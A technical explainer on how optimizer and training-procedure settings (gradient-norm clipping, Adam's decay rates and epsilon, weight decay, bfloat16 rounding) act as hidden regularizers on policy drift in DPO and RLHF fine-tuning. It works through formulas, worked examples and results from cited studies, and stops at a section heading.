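# Gradient clipping and optimizer settings as hidden regularizers in alignment fine-tuning

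## Preference optimization and the ways a policy is kept near its starting point

Preference optimization is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. By then, the model has learned to predict text and usually to follow instructions. Each training example is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. For the prompt "My landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?", one answer might explain how to request a list of deductions and where to file a claim, while the other is only a line of sympathy. A human or machine annotator marks the explanation as preferred, and training changes the model's weights to raise the explanation's probability relative to that of the other answer.

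Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, written π(y | x). A frozen copy from the start of training serves as the reference model, π_ref. The policy should not end up too far from this copy, because training can damage skills the model already has, such as grammar and arithmetic. Tens of thousands of preference comparisons show which answers people like but contain very little information about those skills. When training goes wrong, the model repeats itself, switches languages or follows sound reasoning with an absurd answer.

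Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, traces the penalty for moving a policy away from its starting point to early dialogue agents, which predate large language models. The penalty soon passed into the fine-tuning of pretrained models. The standard method became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a model on good demonstrations, trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then raises the policy's reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Popular models began using DPO in October 2023, after what Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes as a brief delay while people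 found the right data and hyperparameters, specifically "surprisingly low learning rates".

### From a reward to the DPO loss

RLHF maximizes a reward minus a charge for moving:

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and the average is over answers the policy generates. KL divergence measures how different two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

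This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

When one answer scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 with λ = 1 and about 22,000 with λ = 0.1.

DPO runs this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives r = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, puts the probability that an annotator prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the preference margin:

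Δ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

and the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Suppose the reference model gives the deposit explanation a log-probability of −60 and the short line of sympathy −52. After some training, the policy gives them −62 and −60. The explanation's log-probability minus the sympathy line's has risen from −8 to −2, so Δ = 6. With β = 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.69, its value at Δ = 0, to 0.44. But the policy still finds the sympathy line more probable than the explanation, and both answers have become less probable than they were. Lambert describes this fall in both probabilities as a core issue with DPO. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data.

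Rafailov and colleagues use β for both the penalty's weight (λ above) and the multiplier in the DPO loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes this to the derivation, in which DPO inherits β from the solution of the penalized problem. Lambert makes the stronger claim that β explicitly sets the KL distance in DPO, because training steps toward the exact solution for that β.

The DPO loss on a pair, −log σ(βΔ), keeps falling as the margin Δ grows. If a pair appears in the data once, with one label, its loss therefore has no minimum at any finite margin. Kruzhilov (2026) argues along these lines in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that the upward push on the margin does not stop at any finite value on its own. In real runs, the margin plateaus because of the flattening sigmoid, random noise, and two choices about the training procedure, the learning-rate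 decay and the length of the run.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The usual measure of policy drift is the same KL divergence that appears in the RLHF objective:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = average over y drawn from π of [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

Researchers can't sum over all possible answers, so they estimate the KL from samples. Kruzhilov has the policy write eight answers to each of 256 validation prompts, scores them under both models and averages the difference. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the KL for an answer is the sum of the KLs of its tokens. Some papers report this total, and others report the average per token. At 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give), the total is 5 nats for a 100-token answer and 25 for a 500-token answer, so a policy that has learned to write longer answers can have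 a much higher total KL with no change in the per-token average.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is large when the policy gives high probability to answers that are improbable under the reference model, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is large when the policy gives very low probability to answers that are probable under the reference model. The names "forward" and "reverse" don't reliably indicate the order, since Lambert calls the first of these "reverse" KL and Kruzhilov calls it "forward".

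The margin Δ, which training code already computes, is an imperfect substitute for KL because it covers only the answers in the dataset, while KL covers what the policy writes. In one set of DPO runs that Kruzhilov trained with different values of β, the run that moved furthest had a mean validation margin of 152 and a KL of 1.00 per token, and the run that moved least had 12.3 and 0.010. The margins differ by a factor of 12 and the KLs by a factor of 100. The loss is an even worse guide because it depends only on the product βΔ. Two other runs, with different β and learning rates, had nearly identical validation losses but a threefold difference in KL.

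Distance between weights needs no sampling at all. One subtracts the old weights from the new and takes the length of the result, ‖Δθ‖. (This Δθ is a change in weights and has nothing to do with the margin.) Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, use a standard approximation that shows why it can mislead. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each direction in weight space. Imagine two weights, one with sensitivity 100 and one with sensitivity 1. Moving either by 0.1 covers the same distance, but the KL is 0.5 in one case and 0.005 in the other.

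*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared measures of how far a policy has moved from its starting point by how well each predicted forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. In a small image classifier, KL(π_ref ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. For language models, KL explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, with KL estimated from only 100 examples. KL is therefore a decent but imperfect proxy for damage to old skills, and a better one than weight distance wherever the two have been compared.

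Models that drift by similar amounts from their starting point can differ in quality. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on translation pairs, without preference data. Training only the bottom four and top eight layers raised its score for translation out of four pivot languages by 3.3 points at a KL of 0.12. LoRA, which trains small added matrices, lowered the score by 6.3 points at a KL of 0.11.

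### Restraints in the loss and restraints in the procedure

Some of what keeps a policy near its starting point is in the loss function: the KL penalty in RLHF, the coefficient β in DPO, and ratio clipping in PPO. The rest is in the training procedure, including gradient-norm clipping, optimizer constants, the learning rate and its schedule, and the number of steps. Authors tend to discuss the loss at length and describe the procedure only in an appendix, if at all.

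Two of these restraints are ratio clipping and gradient-norm clipping. Ratio clipping compares each answer's probability under the current policy with its probability when the current round of updates began. As *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains, once that ratio passes a limit in the direction the reward favors, the answer stops contributing to the reward gradient, but the gradient of the KL penalty is unchanged. With a limit of 1.2, for example, a well-rewarded answer that has become 1.25 times as probable no longer contributes to the reward gradient. Gradient-norm clipping acts on the gradient for the whole batch, including the KL penalty, and shrinks it if its norm exceeds a set limit.

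*Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) derives a clipped training objective by applying gradient clipping inside an idealized algorithm called policy mirror descent. But the "gradient" in that derivation is the advantage, a score for how much better an answer is than average, not the vector of derivatives that a training program clips.

The KL penalty in the loss also interacts with gradient clipping. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that the penalty's gradient grows without bound as the reference probability of an answer approaches zero. The penalty is meant to steady the policy, but it can then produce the largest gradients in the run. Gradient-norm clipping shrinks these gradients without changing their direction, so it doesn't correct an update that points the wrong way.

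### One training step, in order

Here is a single DPO step, with β = 0.1 and a max norm (the clipping threshold) of 1.

1. Loss. The program runs the policy and the reference model on a batch of pairs, computes Δ for each pair and averages −log σ(βΔ).
2. Gradient. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. For one pair the result is −β σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]. The multiplier in front has size 0.05 at the start of training and 0.035 once Δ reaches 6, so pairs that the policy has already learned pull less.
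3. Gradient-norm clipping. The program measures the length ‖g‖ of the gradient and multiplies the gradient by min(1, max norm / ‖g‖). If the length is 5, every entry shrinks to a fifth of its value. If the length is 0.8, nothing happens.
4. Optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in its plain form passes the gradient on as it is. Adam, the usual choice for language models, first divides each weight's averaged gradient by its recent typical size.
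5. Learning rate. The program multiplies the optimizer's output by the learning rate for that step, which a schedule usually raises at first and then lowers.
6. New weights. The program subtracts the result from the old weights and fetches the next batch.

The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used training library, gives the same order: the backward pass, then clipping "if desired", then the optimizer step. Its entry for *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* specifies that the norm is computed over all gradients together, as if they formed one vector. Under SGD, a single layer with a very large gradient can therefore shrink the update to every other layer. Some low-precision training multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep tiny gradients from vanishing, and PyTorch advises dividing that factor out before clipping. If a program uses a factor of 1,024 and skips this division, its effective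 clipping threshold is 1/1,024 of the configured value.

Rounding at the last stage can also hold the policy in place. In bfloat16, a compact number format, values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a weight of 0.02 that receives an update of 0.000001 rounds back to where it was. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning updates to this rounding. When they repeated the training in the finer float32 format, the sparsity disappeared. The two models performed equally well despite the large difference in how many weights had changed.

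Gradient clipping and the optimizer steps that follow it work the same way whether the gradient comes from DPO, PPO or an unrelated task such as spam classification. Their settings can therefore restrain a policy without appearing in the formula for its loss.

### When a setting counts as a hidden regularizer

A regularizer is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training signal as closely as it could. A training setting acts as a hidden regularizer if changing it alone, with the loss and the data fixed, changes how far the policy moves from the reference model. Lambert's "implicit regularization" is the tendency of reinforcement learning to stay close to its starting point because it trains on the policy's own answers. Unlike a hidden regularizer, this effect depends on where the answers come from, not on the value of a setting.

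*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) reports a similar experiment in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, but it measured forgetting instead of KL. The experiment repeated a set of runs on an arithmetic puzzle task with gradient clipping switched off. Final performance changed, and a pronounced gap opened between runs that minimized one direction of KL and runs that minimized the other, but forgetting still depended mainly on the learning rate. This suggests that the learning rate is more likely than clipping to be a hidden regularizer, while clipping mattered for stability. Preference optimization has different gradients and may behave differently.

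With a learning rate of zero, the policy never drifts but also learns nothing, so drift has to be judged alongside some measure of what the policy has learned. Rafailov and colleagues did this in the original DPO experiments. They trained models to write positive film reviews, plotted reward against KL over 22 runs, and found that DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL. Across runs, they varied β for DPO and the target KL for PPO, which are the settings each method uses to limit drift. Such a plot compares methods at equal drift, which is far better than comparing single runs, but it cannot separate the effect of a loss from the effect of optimizer settings that all the runs share.

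When one preference-optimization method beats another, how much of the gap comes from the loss, and how much from optimizer settings that let one policy move further from its starting point than the other? Would the ranking hold if both methods had received the same tuning?

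## How Adam sets the size of each update

Plain SGD moves a weight in proportion to its gradient, so a loss with gradients ten times as large moves the policy's weights ten times as far in one step. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) designed for noisy objectives, removes most of this dependence by giving each weight its own step size based on that weight's recent gradients. In preference optimization, the learning rate therefore mostly determines how far each weight moves per step, while the loss mainly determines the direction.

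### The update rule

For every weight θ, Adam keeps two running averages, m and v. At step t, with gradient g_t, it updates both and then moves the weight:

m_t = ρ1 · m_{t−1} + (1 − ρ1) · g_t

v_t = ρ2 · v_{t−1} + (1 − ρ2) · g_t²

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − ρ1^t)

v̂_t = v_t / (1 − ρ2^t)

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here m averages the gradient and v averages its square. The decay rates ρ1 and ρ2 set how quickly old gradients fade. At the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, a gradient loses half its influence on m in about 7 steps and half its influence on v in about 700. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, and the third and fourth lines correct for this. On the first step, for example, m is 0.1 · g, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores it to g.

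The learning rate is η, and ε is a small constant that stops division by near-zero values. Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly uses a learning rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁶, but often keeps their ε. (TensorFlow and PyTorch have also differed in exactly where ε enters the formula, which matters for some PPO code.)

### Why the scale of the loss cancels

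Suppose a weight receives the same gradient g at every step. Then m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g, so their ratio is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by almost exactly η. With η = 10⁻⁶, two weights with steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001 both move by about 10⁻⁶ per step. SGD would move the first weight a hundred times as far as the second.

The same cancellation happens when a constant multiplies the whole loss. Summing the DPO loss over a batch of 64 pairs instead of averaging it makes every gradient 64 times as large, and with SGD every step grows by the same factor. With Adam, m̂ grows by a factor of 64 and v̂ by 64², but the update hardly changes because Adam divides m̂ by the square root of v̂. The cancellation holds only when the constant multiplies the entire loss for the entire run. Multiplying the KL penalty alone changes the direction of the gradient, and Adam doesn't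 correct for that change.

The cancellation also fails once gradients are about as small as ε. For a steady gradient g, the step is η · |g| / (|g| + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is half the learning rate at |g| = 10⁻⁸ and about 1% of it at |g| = 10⁻¹⁰. When gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam behaves like SGD with a very high learning rate, and multiplying the loss by ten makes the steps nearly ten times as large.

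How close do real runs come to this? Kruzhilov measured gradients at the start of DPO training that averaged between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per weight, for very low values of β. Even the lower figure is about 400 times the default ε. (A low enough β would still bring ε into play.)

Reinforcement learning gradients can be much smaller. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, recorded Adam's internal state 50 steps into a run on coding problems, with η = 10⁻⁶. For each weight they calculated η / (√v̂ + ε), the number by which Adam multiplies the averaged gradient. Most values lay between 1 and 10, which means √v̂ was roughly between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. For these weights, an ε of 10⁻⁸ shortens the step by 1% to 10%. The highest values were around 100, the maximum this ε allows at this learning rate, so ε was already limiting the steps of some weights. By the same arithmetic,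 raising ε to 10⁻⁶ would have cut the steps of most weights by between half and nine-tenths, acting as a strong regularizer that does not appear in the loss.

### How large a single step can get

Kingma and Ba describe the learning rate as an approximate upper bound on the size of each step. They compare this bound to a trust region, a neighborhood of the current weights within which the gradient is still informative. This neighborhood is in weight space, so it does not cap KL divergence.

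The bound is also approximate. Kingma and Ba give a worst case of η · (1 − ρ1) / √(1 − ρ2), or about 3.2η at the default decay rates, for a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step. But several large gradients in a row can produce a larger step than a single one. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) tested 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a series of gradients of 1. The step peaked at 6.57η on the twelfth large gradient, because m had by then moved most of the way to its new value while v had barely changed. The true ceiling is 7.27η at the default decay rates and 1.16η with ρ2 = 0.95.

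Miahi and Belilovsky argue that such bursts are unlikely in reinforcement learning, since about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at every step. That rules out long runs of zero gradients but not a sudden rise from small gradients to large ones, and they did not measure the ratio of m̂ to √v̂ in training. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, bounded a weight's average step instead. Over a long enough run, the average cannot be much larger than η unless v changes enormously. When ρ1 and ρ2 are equal, no single step can exceed η.

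### What ρ2 does when the gradient shrinks

With β = 0.1, the multiplier in the DPO gradient falls to a tenth of its starting value once the preference margin Δ reaches about 29. Under SGD, with everything else equal, the steps would also shrink to a tenth of their starting size. Whether they shrink under Adam depends on ρ2.

In this made-up example without noise, a weight receives a gradient of 1 for 200 steps and then a gradient of 0.1. The table gives the size of the update after the drop as a fraction of the learning rate, except for SGD, where it is a fraction of the update's size before the drop.

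| Steps since the gradient fell | Adam, ρ2 = 0.999 | Adam, ρ2 = 0.95 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

After 100 steps, m̂ is about 0.1 in both Adam columns. With ρ2 = 0.999, v̂ still consists mostly of the old, large gradients. Its value is 0.64 and its square root is 0.80, so the update is 0.1 / 0.80 = 0.125 of the learning rate. With ρ2 = 0.95, the old gradients have almost disappeared, v̂ is 0.016 and its square root is 0.126, so the update has recovered to 0.79 of the learning rate. The same recovery would take about 3,400 steps at ρ2 = 0.999, but most of the reinforcement learning experiments described below last between 150 and 500 steps.

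So over a short run, a high ρ2 makes Adam act rather like SGD with a separate fixed learning rate for each weight, and the policy changes more slowly as the loss flattens. With ρ2 = 0.95, Adam soon rescales the smaller gradient, and the margin keeps growing at nearly the old speed. But a high ρ2 gives less protection against a sudden spike in the gradient. If the gradient in the example rose from 0.1 to 1 after 200 steps, the update twelve steps later would be 2.8η with ρ2 = 0.999 and 1.1η with ρ2 = 0.95.

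Both values are common. PyTorch's default is 0.999, while Miahi and Belilovsky list 0.95 for Llama 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Two teams can train with the same loss and learning rate but get different amounts of slowing if one copies one of these recipes and the other keeps the default.

### What gradient noise changes

Real gradients come from small batches and vary from step to step. If a weight's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation s, Adam's average step is roughly

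η · μ / √(μ² + s²)

When s is much larger than μ, the average step is much smaller than the learning rate. Kingma and Ba consider this desirable because Adam takes smaller steps when the direction is uncertain. They call the ratio of m̂ to √v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio.

Noise can also make ρ2 nearly irrelevant. If the gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the average step is 0.1η. If the mean falls to 0.1 and the noise stays the same, √v̂ stays near 10 and the average step falls to 0.01η for any ρ2, so Adam slows down as much as SGD would. If the noise falls by the same factor as the mean, the contrast in the table reappears. DPO can produce either case. Its multiplier scales a pair's entire gradient, so when the margins of all pairs grow together, signal and noise shrink together. When the policy has learned the easy pairs but not the hard or mislabeled ones, much of the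 noise remains.

Over 100 steps, a steady gradient moves a weight by 100η, while pure noise moves it by only about 10η because most of the steps cancel. Two runs with the same learning rate can therefore differ greatly in how far their weights move.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Adam's running average m and the next gradient. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, which is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches, and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, which means the two directions were almost unrelated. They attribute the low value to the policy altering its own training data as it changes. Ordinary sampling noise would produce the same number, though, so the measurement doesn't confirm their explanation.

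### RMSprop and SGD as alternatives

Rafailov and colleagues trained the original DPO models with RMSprop, a close relative of Adam. It divides the current gradient by a running average of its size but does not average the gradient itself:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · g_t / (√v_t + ε)

A steady gradient still moves each weight by about η per step in the long run, so multiplying the DPO loss by a constant would have made little difference in those experiments either. Individual steps are noisier without m, but the noise largely cancels over a run. The more important difference is at the start, because this form of RMSprop doesn't correct for starting v at zero. Its first step is η / √(1 − ρ2), which is 10η for ρ2 = 0.99 and about 32η for ρ2 = 0.999. Kingma and Ba found that omitting the correction often made training diverge when ρ2 was close to 1. A low learning rate in the first steps hides the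 problem.

Unlike Adam, SGD with momentum averages gradients without dividing by their size. With the usual momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of η, a steady gradient g eventually moves a weight by 10ηg per step, ten times as far as plain SGD at the same learning rate.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared all four optimizers in reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. They trained three models on math problems whose answers were checked automatically. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens. The last column gives the share of weights that changed by more than 10⁻⁵ by the end of training.

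| Optimizer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Weights changed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 55.6 | 46.0 | 29.2 | 8.7% |
| RMSprop | 57.5 | 46.8 | 29.5 | 13.5% |
| SGD | 55.8 | 48.6 | 29.4 | 0.01% |
| SGD with momentum | 47.1 | 48.9 | 27.4 | 0.01% |

SGD did as well as AdamW here. It was 8.7 points ahead on coding problems and 0.6 to 1.5 points behind after a longer run of 500 steps on synthetic tasks. It also roughly matched AdamW in a smaller test with PPO. This is surprising, since SGD has a poor record in training language models.

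The differences between individual scores deserve less attention. Two of the six benchmarks are mathematics competitions with 30 questions each, so a single question is worth 3.3 points. The apparent failure of SGD with momentum on Qwen3-8B comes entirely from these two. The tuning was also uneven. Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B but used 10⁻⁶ for AdamW throughout. The experiment does show that SGD can work in this setting, given a learning rate about 100,000 times as high as AdamW's. Rates of 0.1 and 1 gave similar rewards, while training was too slow at 0.01 and collapsed at 10.

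Mukherjee and colleagues explain the result partly by the spread of √v across weights, which was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. They reason that if all weights have similar gradients, giving each its own step size has little benefit. But a smaller absolute spread doesn't show that the gradients are similar relative to their size. Shrinking every gradient by a factor of 22 would shrink the spread by the same factor and leave Adam's updates unchanged. By their own figures, the multiplier η / (√v̂ + ε) ranged from about 0.1 to 100, so Adam was still scaling the gradients of different weights very differently.

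The column of changed weights is also easy to misread. SGD's learning rate of 0.1 multiplies each gradient by 0.1, whereas Adam multiplied most of them by between 1 and 10. Most weights therefore moved much less under SGD, and many may have moved by less than the 10⁻⁵ cutoff. But the policy didn't necessarily stay closer to the reference model. In one of Kruzhilov's DPO runs, which used SGD with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, gradients at the start averaged 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the first step moved the average weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ could have moved it 300 times as far. Yet by the end of the SGD run, the policy had drifted to a large KL of 0.83 per token. SGD concentrates its movement on the weights with the largest gradients, where a small change has the most effect on the loss.

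Kruzhilov's runs show that DPO can move a policy far under plain SGD, though they were not a controlled comparison of optimizers. With SGD, update size also depends on the scale of the loss again, so in preference optimization every constant in the loss would affect drift.

### Weight decay

In addition to Adam's update, AdamW subtracts η · κ · θ from each weight at every step, where κ is the weight-decay coefficient. The older method, an L2 penalty, adds κθ to the gradient before Adam computes its averages. Adam then divides the penalty by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient, so the penalty shrinks weights with small gradients more strongly and has less effect when the loss is multiplied by a large constant. AdamW applies weight decay outside this division, so multiplying the loss by a constant does not change training, apart from the effect of ε.

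Xie and Li showed that weight decay limits the size of the weights, even though the loss contains no such limit. If AdamW converges, it converges to a point where no weight is larger than 1/κ in absolute value, and that point satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum of the loss within this limit. The proof assumes gradients from the full dataset, ρ1 no greater than ρ2, and a learning rate that never rises but whose sum over infinitely many steps is infinite. They tested the limit on a small two-layer language model with κ set to 1 and 2. The weights stayed within it when ρ1 and ρ2 were equal and when they were 0.9 and 0.95. At the default 0.9 and 0.999, the weights exceeded it because ηκ was too large compared with 1 − ρ2.

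In fine-tuning, the limit that weight decay places on weights is too loose to matter. Mukherjee and colleagues used κ = 0.01 in some of their AdamW runs, which allows weights of up to 100, while typical weights in language models are about 0.01. The gradual pull is also negligible. With η = 10⁻⁶ and κ = 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100 million, so a thousand steps shrink it by 0.001%. Over those steps, a weight of 0.02 loses 0.0000002, while Adam's ordinary updates could move it by up to about 0.001. At these settings, weight decay does almost nothing to limit policy drift, and it pulls weights toward zero rather than toward the reference model.

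### Updates too small for the number format

An update of 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 vanishes in bfloat16 because the format keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near a weight w, its values are

2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

apart, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For w = 0.02 the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, and an update has to exceed half of that to change the stored weight.

Small updates add up if the training program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. After about 61 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction, the 32-bit value crosses the midpoint between two adjacent bfloat16 values, and the bfloat16 weight changes by 0.00012. Without the copy, each update is rounded away before the next one is applied, so the weight stays the same no matter how many identical updates it receives.

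This applies to most weights in a language model. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight sizes between 0.010 and 0.018 in five models. In reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 99% of bfloat16 weights did not change from one step to the next, although about 99% of gradients were nonzero. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that over whole training runs, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of bfloat16 weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity of these updates mainly to the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs for stability.

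Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, directly tested the effect of the 32-bit copy on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These models learned from demonstrations, not preferences. Singh trained each one with and without the copy and counted how often it completed simulated object-handling tasks. The runs without the copy stored most of their trainable weights in bfloat16.

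| Model | Learning rate | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁴ | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The copy helped moderately at the higher learning rates. The gap at 10⁻⁴ shrank from 10.2 points to 4.2 when SmolVLA planned its movements more often. At the lower rates, training without the copy mostly failed, though even the models with the copy were undertrained. The training loss was a poor indicator of these failures. For π0.5 at the lower rate, the loss ended at 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it, while success differed by 76 points.

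Singh found that rounding erased between 79% and 99% of SmolVLA's updates when all trainable weights were in bfloat16. If every Adam step had been as large as the learning rate of 10⁻⁴, rounding would have erased only about 12%. Most steps must therefore have been much smaller than the learning rate, as the formula for noisy gradients predicts.

Preference optimization often uses learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or less, lower than any in Singh's table. The robot results don't show how much a missing copy would reduce preference accuracy, but the rounding works the same way for any loss. A run without the copy could show very little policy drift simply because most of its weights could not change. A missing copy is also easy to overlook. Singh examined 12 open codebases for robot models and found that 9 had a default or documented recipe that stored trainable weights in bfloat16 without one. SmolVLA's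 code accepted a setting for 32-bit weights but did not apply it.

Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights prevents updates from being lost but not from being delayed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied reinforcement learning systems in which the optimizer holds 32-bit weights while a bfloat16 copy generates the answers for training. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the policy generating the answers was 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer. In one test on logic puzzles, a single optimizer step raised accuracy from 17% to 84% when a 32-bit model generated the answers. With a bfloat16 model, accuracy was still 19% after three steps.

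Their remedy is stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighboring bfloat16 values at random, with the nearer one more likely. An update of 0.000001 to a weight near 0.02 then changes the probability of picking each value by about 0.8 percentage points, and across many weights these shifts add up to the right average change. The program also has to compute the loss on the same rounded copy, or training can collapse. In 25 matched comparisons on models of up to four billion parameters, this method scored more than one point higher in 18 and more than one point lower in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. A few puzzle tasks account for much of that average, and Gao and Gao ran several of the settings only once.

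Stochastic rounding did worse than ordinary rounding on only one task, about functions that transform lists, where it reached 52.3% accuracy against 66.8%. This is the most interesting result for hidden regularizers. Without the delay that ordinary rounding causes, the policy learned within 29 steps to skip its reasoning and write only an answer, and it kept doing so. Gao and Gao then deliberately restored a delay by generating answers from a moving average of the weights over roughly the last 20 steps. Accuracy rose to about 71% in both runs, so the moving average restrained the policy better than the number format had.

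DPO trains on a fixed dataset of answers, so a delayed policy can't degrade its own training data in this way. But mixed-precision DPO also computes its loss with rounded weights, so small updates should affect the loss only after a similar delay.

The delay can also distort measurements of drift. In one of Gao and Gao's runs with ordinary rounding, the bfloat16 model solved 59.8% of a set of coding problems, while the 32-bit weights saved at the same step solved 9.1%. A researcher who calculated KL from the saved 32-bit weights would have measured a very different policy from the one that produced the training curve.

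## What gradient-norm clipping does under SGD and under Adam

With gradient-norm clipping at a threshold C (the max norm), the optimizer receives, in place of a gradient g,

g′ = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed this rule for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time using the same weights at every step. Backpropagation through such a network multiplies one matrix per element, so the gradient can grow exponentially with sequence length, and a single huge step can undo much of the training. An earlier version by Mikolov capped each entry of the gradient separately, which can change the gradient's direction.

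Pascanu and colleagues concluded from their experiments with SGD that clipping "does not act as a regularizer". On the Nottingham music dataset, clipping lowered the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48 and the training loss from 3.67 to 3.21. A regularizer would normally raise the training loss. In preference optimization, the effect of clipping depends on the optimizer and on how often the gradient norm exceeds the threshold, which may be never, only during rare spikes, or at every step.

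### A cap on every SGD step

A threshold that the gradient never exceeds has no effect. If only rare spikes exceed it, clipping shortens those steps and leaves the others alone. In either case, no step of plain SGD can be longer than ηC, so the weights cannot end up farther from their starting point than

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ C · (η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T)

The sum in parentheses is the run's learning-rate budget. With C = 1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.2. A change of that size, spread evenly over four billion weights, moves each weight by about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Momentum of 0.9 raises the limit tenfold. The limit applies to how far the weights move, not to KL divergence.

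When the gradient norm exceeds the threshold C at every SGD step, each step has length ηC, where η is the learning rate. Doubling C and halving η then changes nothing, and neither does multiplying the loss by a constant. The steps also no longer shrink as the policy learns. If the gradient norm falls from 50 to 5 as the preference margin grows, unclipped steps shrink to a tenth of their length. With C = 1, every step has length η, so the policy moves as fast on pairs it has mostly learned as it did at the start.

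At the same learning rate, these clipped steps are still shorter than unclipped ones. But without clipping, the learning rate has to be low enough for the steepest part of the loss. *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* proves that, for a class of functions whose steepness can vary widely, clipped gradient descent can converge arbitrarily faster than gradient descent with a fixed step size. Using clipping to raise the learning rate may therefore move the policy farther than training without clipping would.

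### Why Adam cancels most clipping

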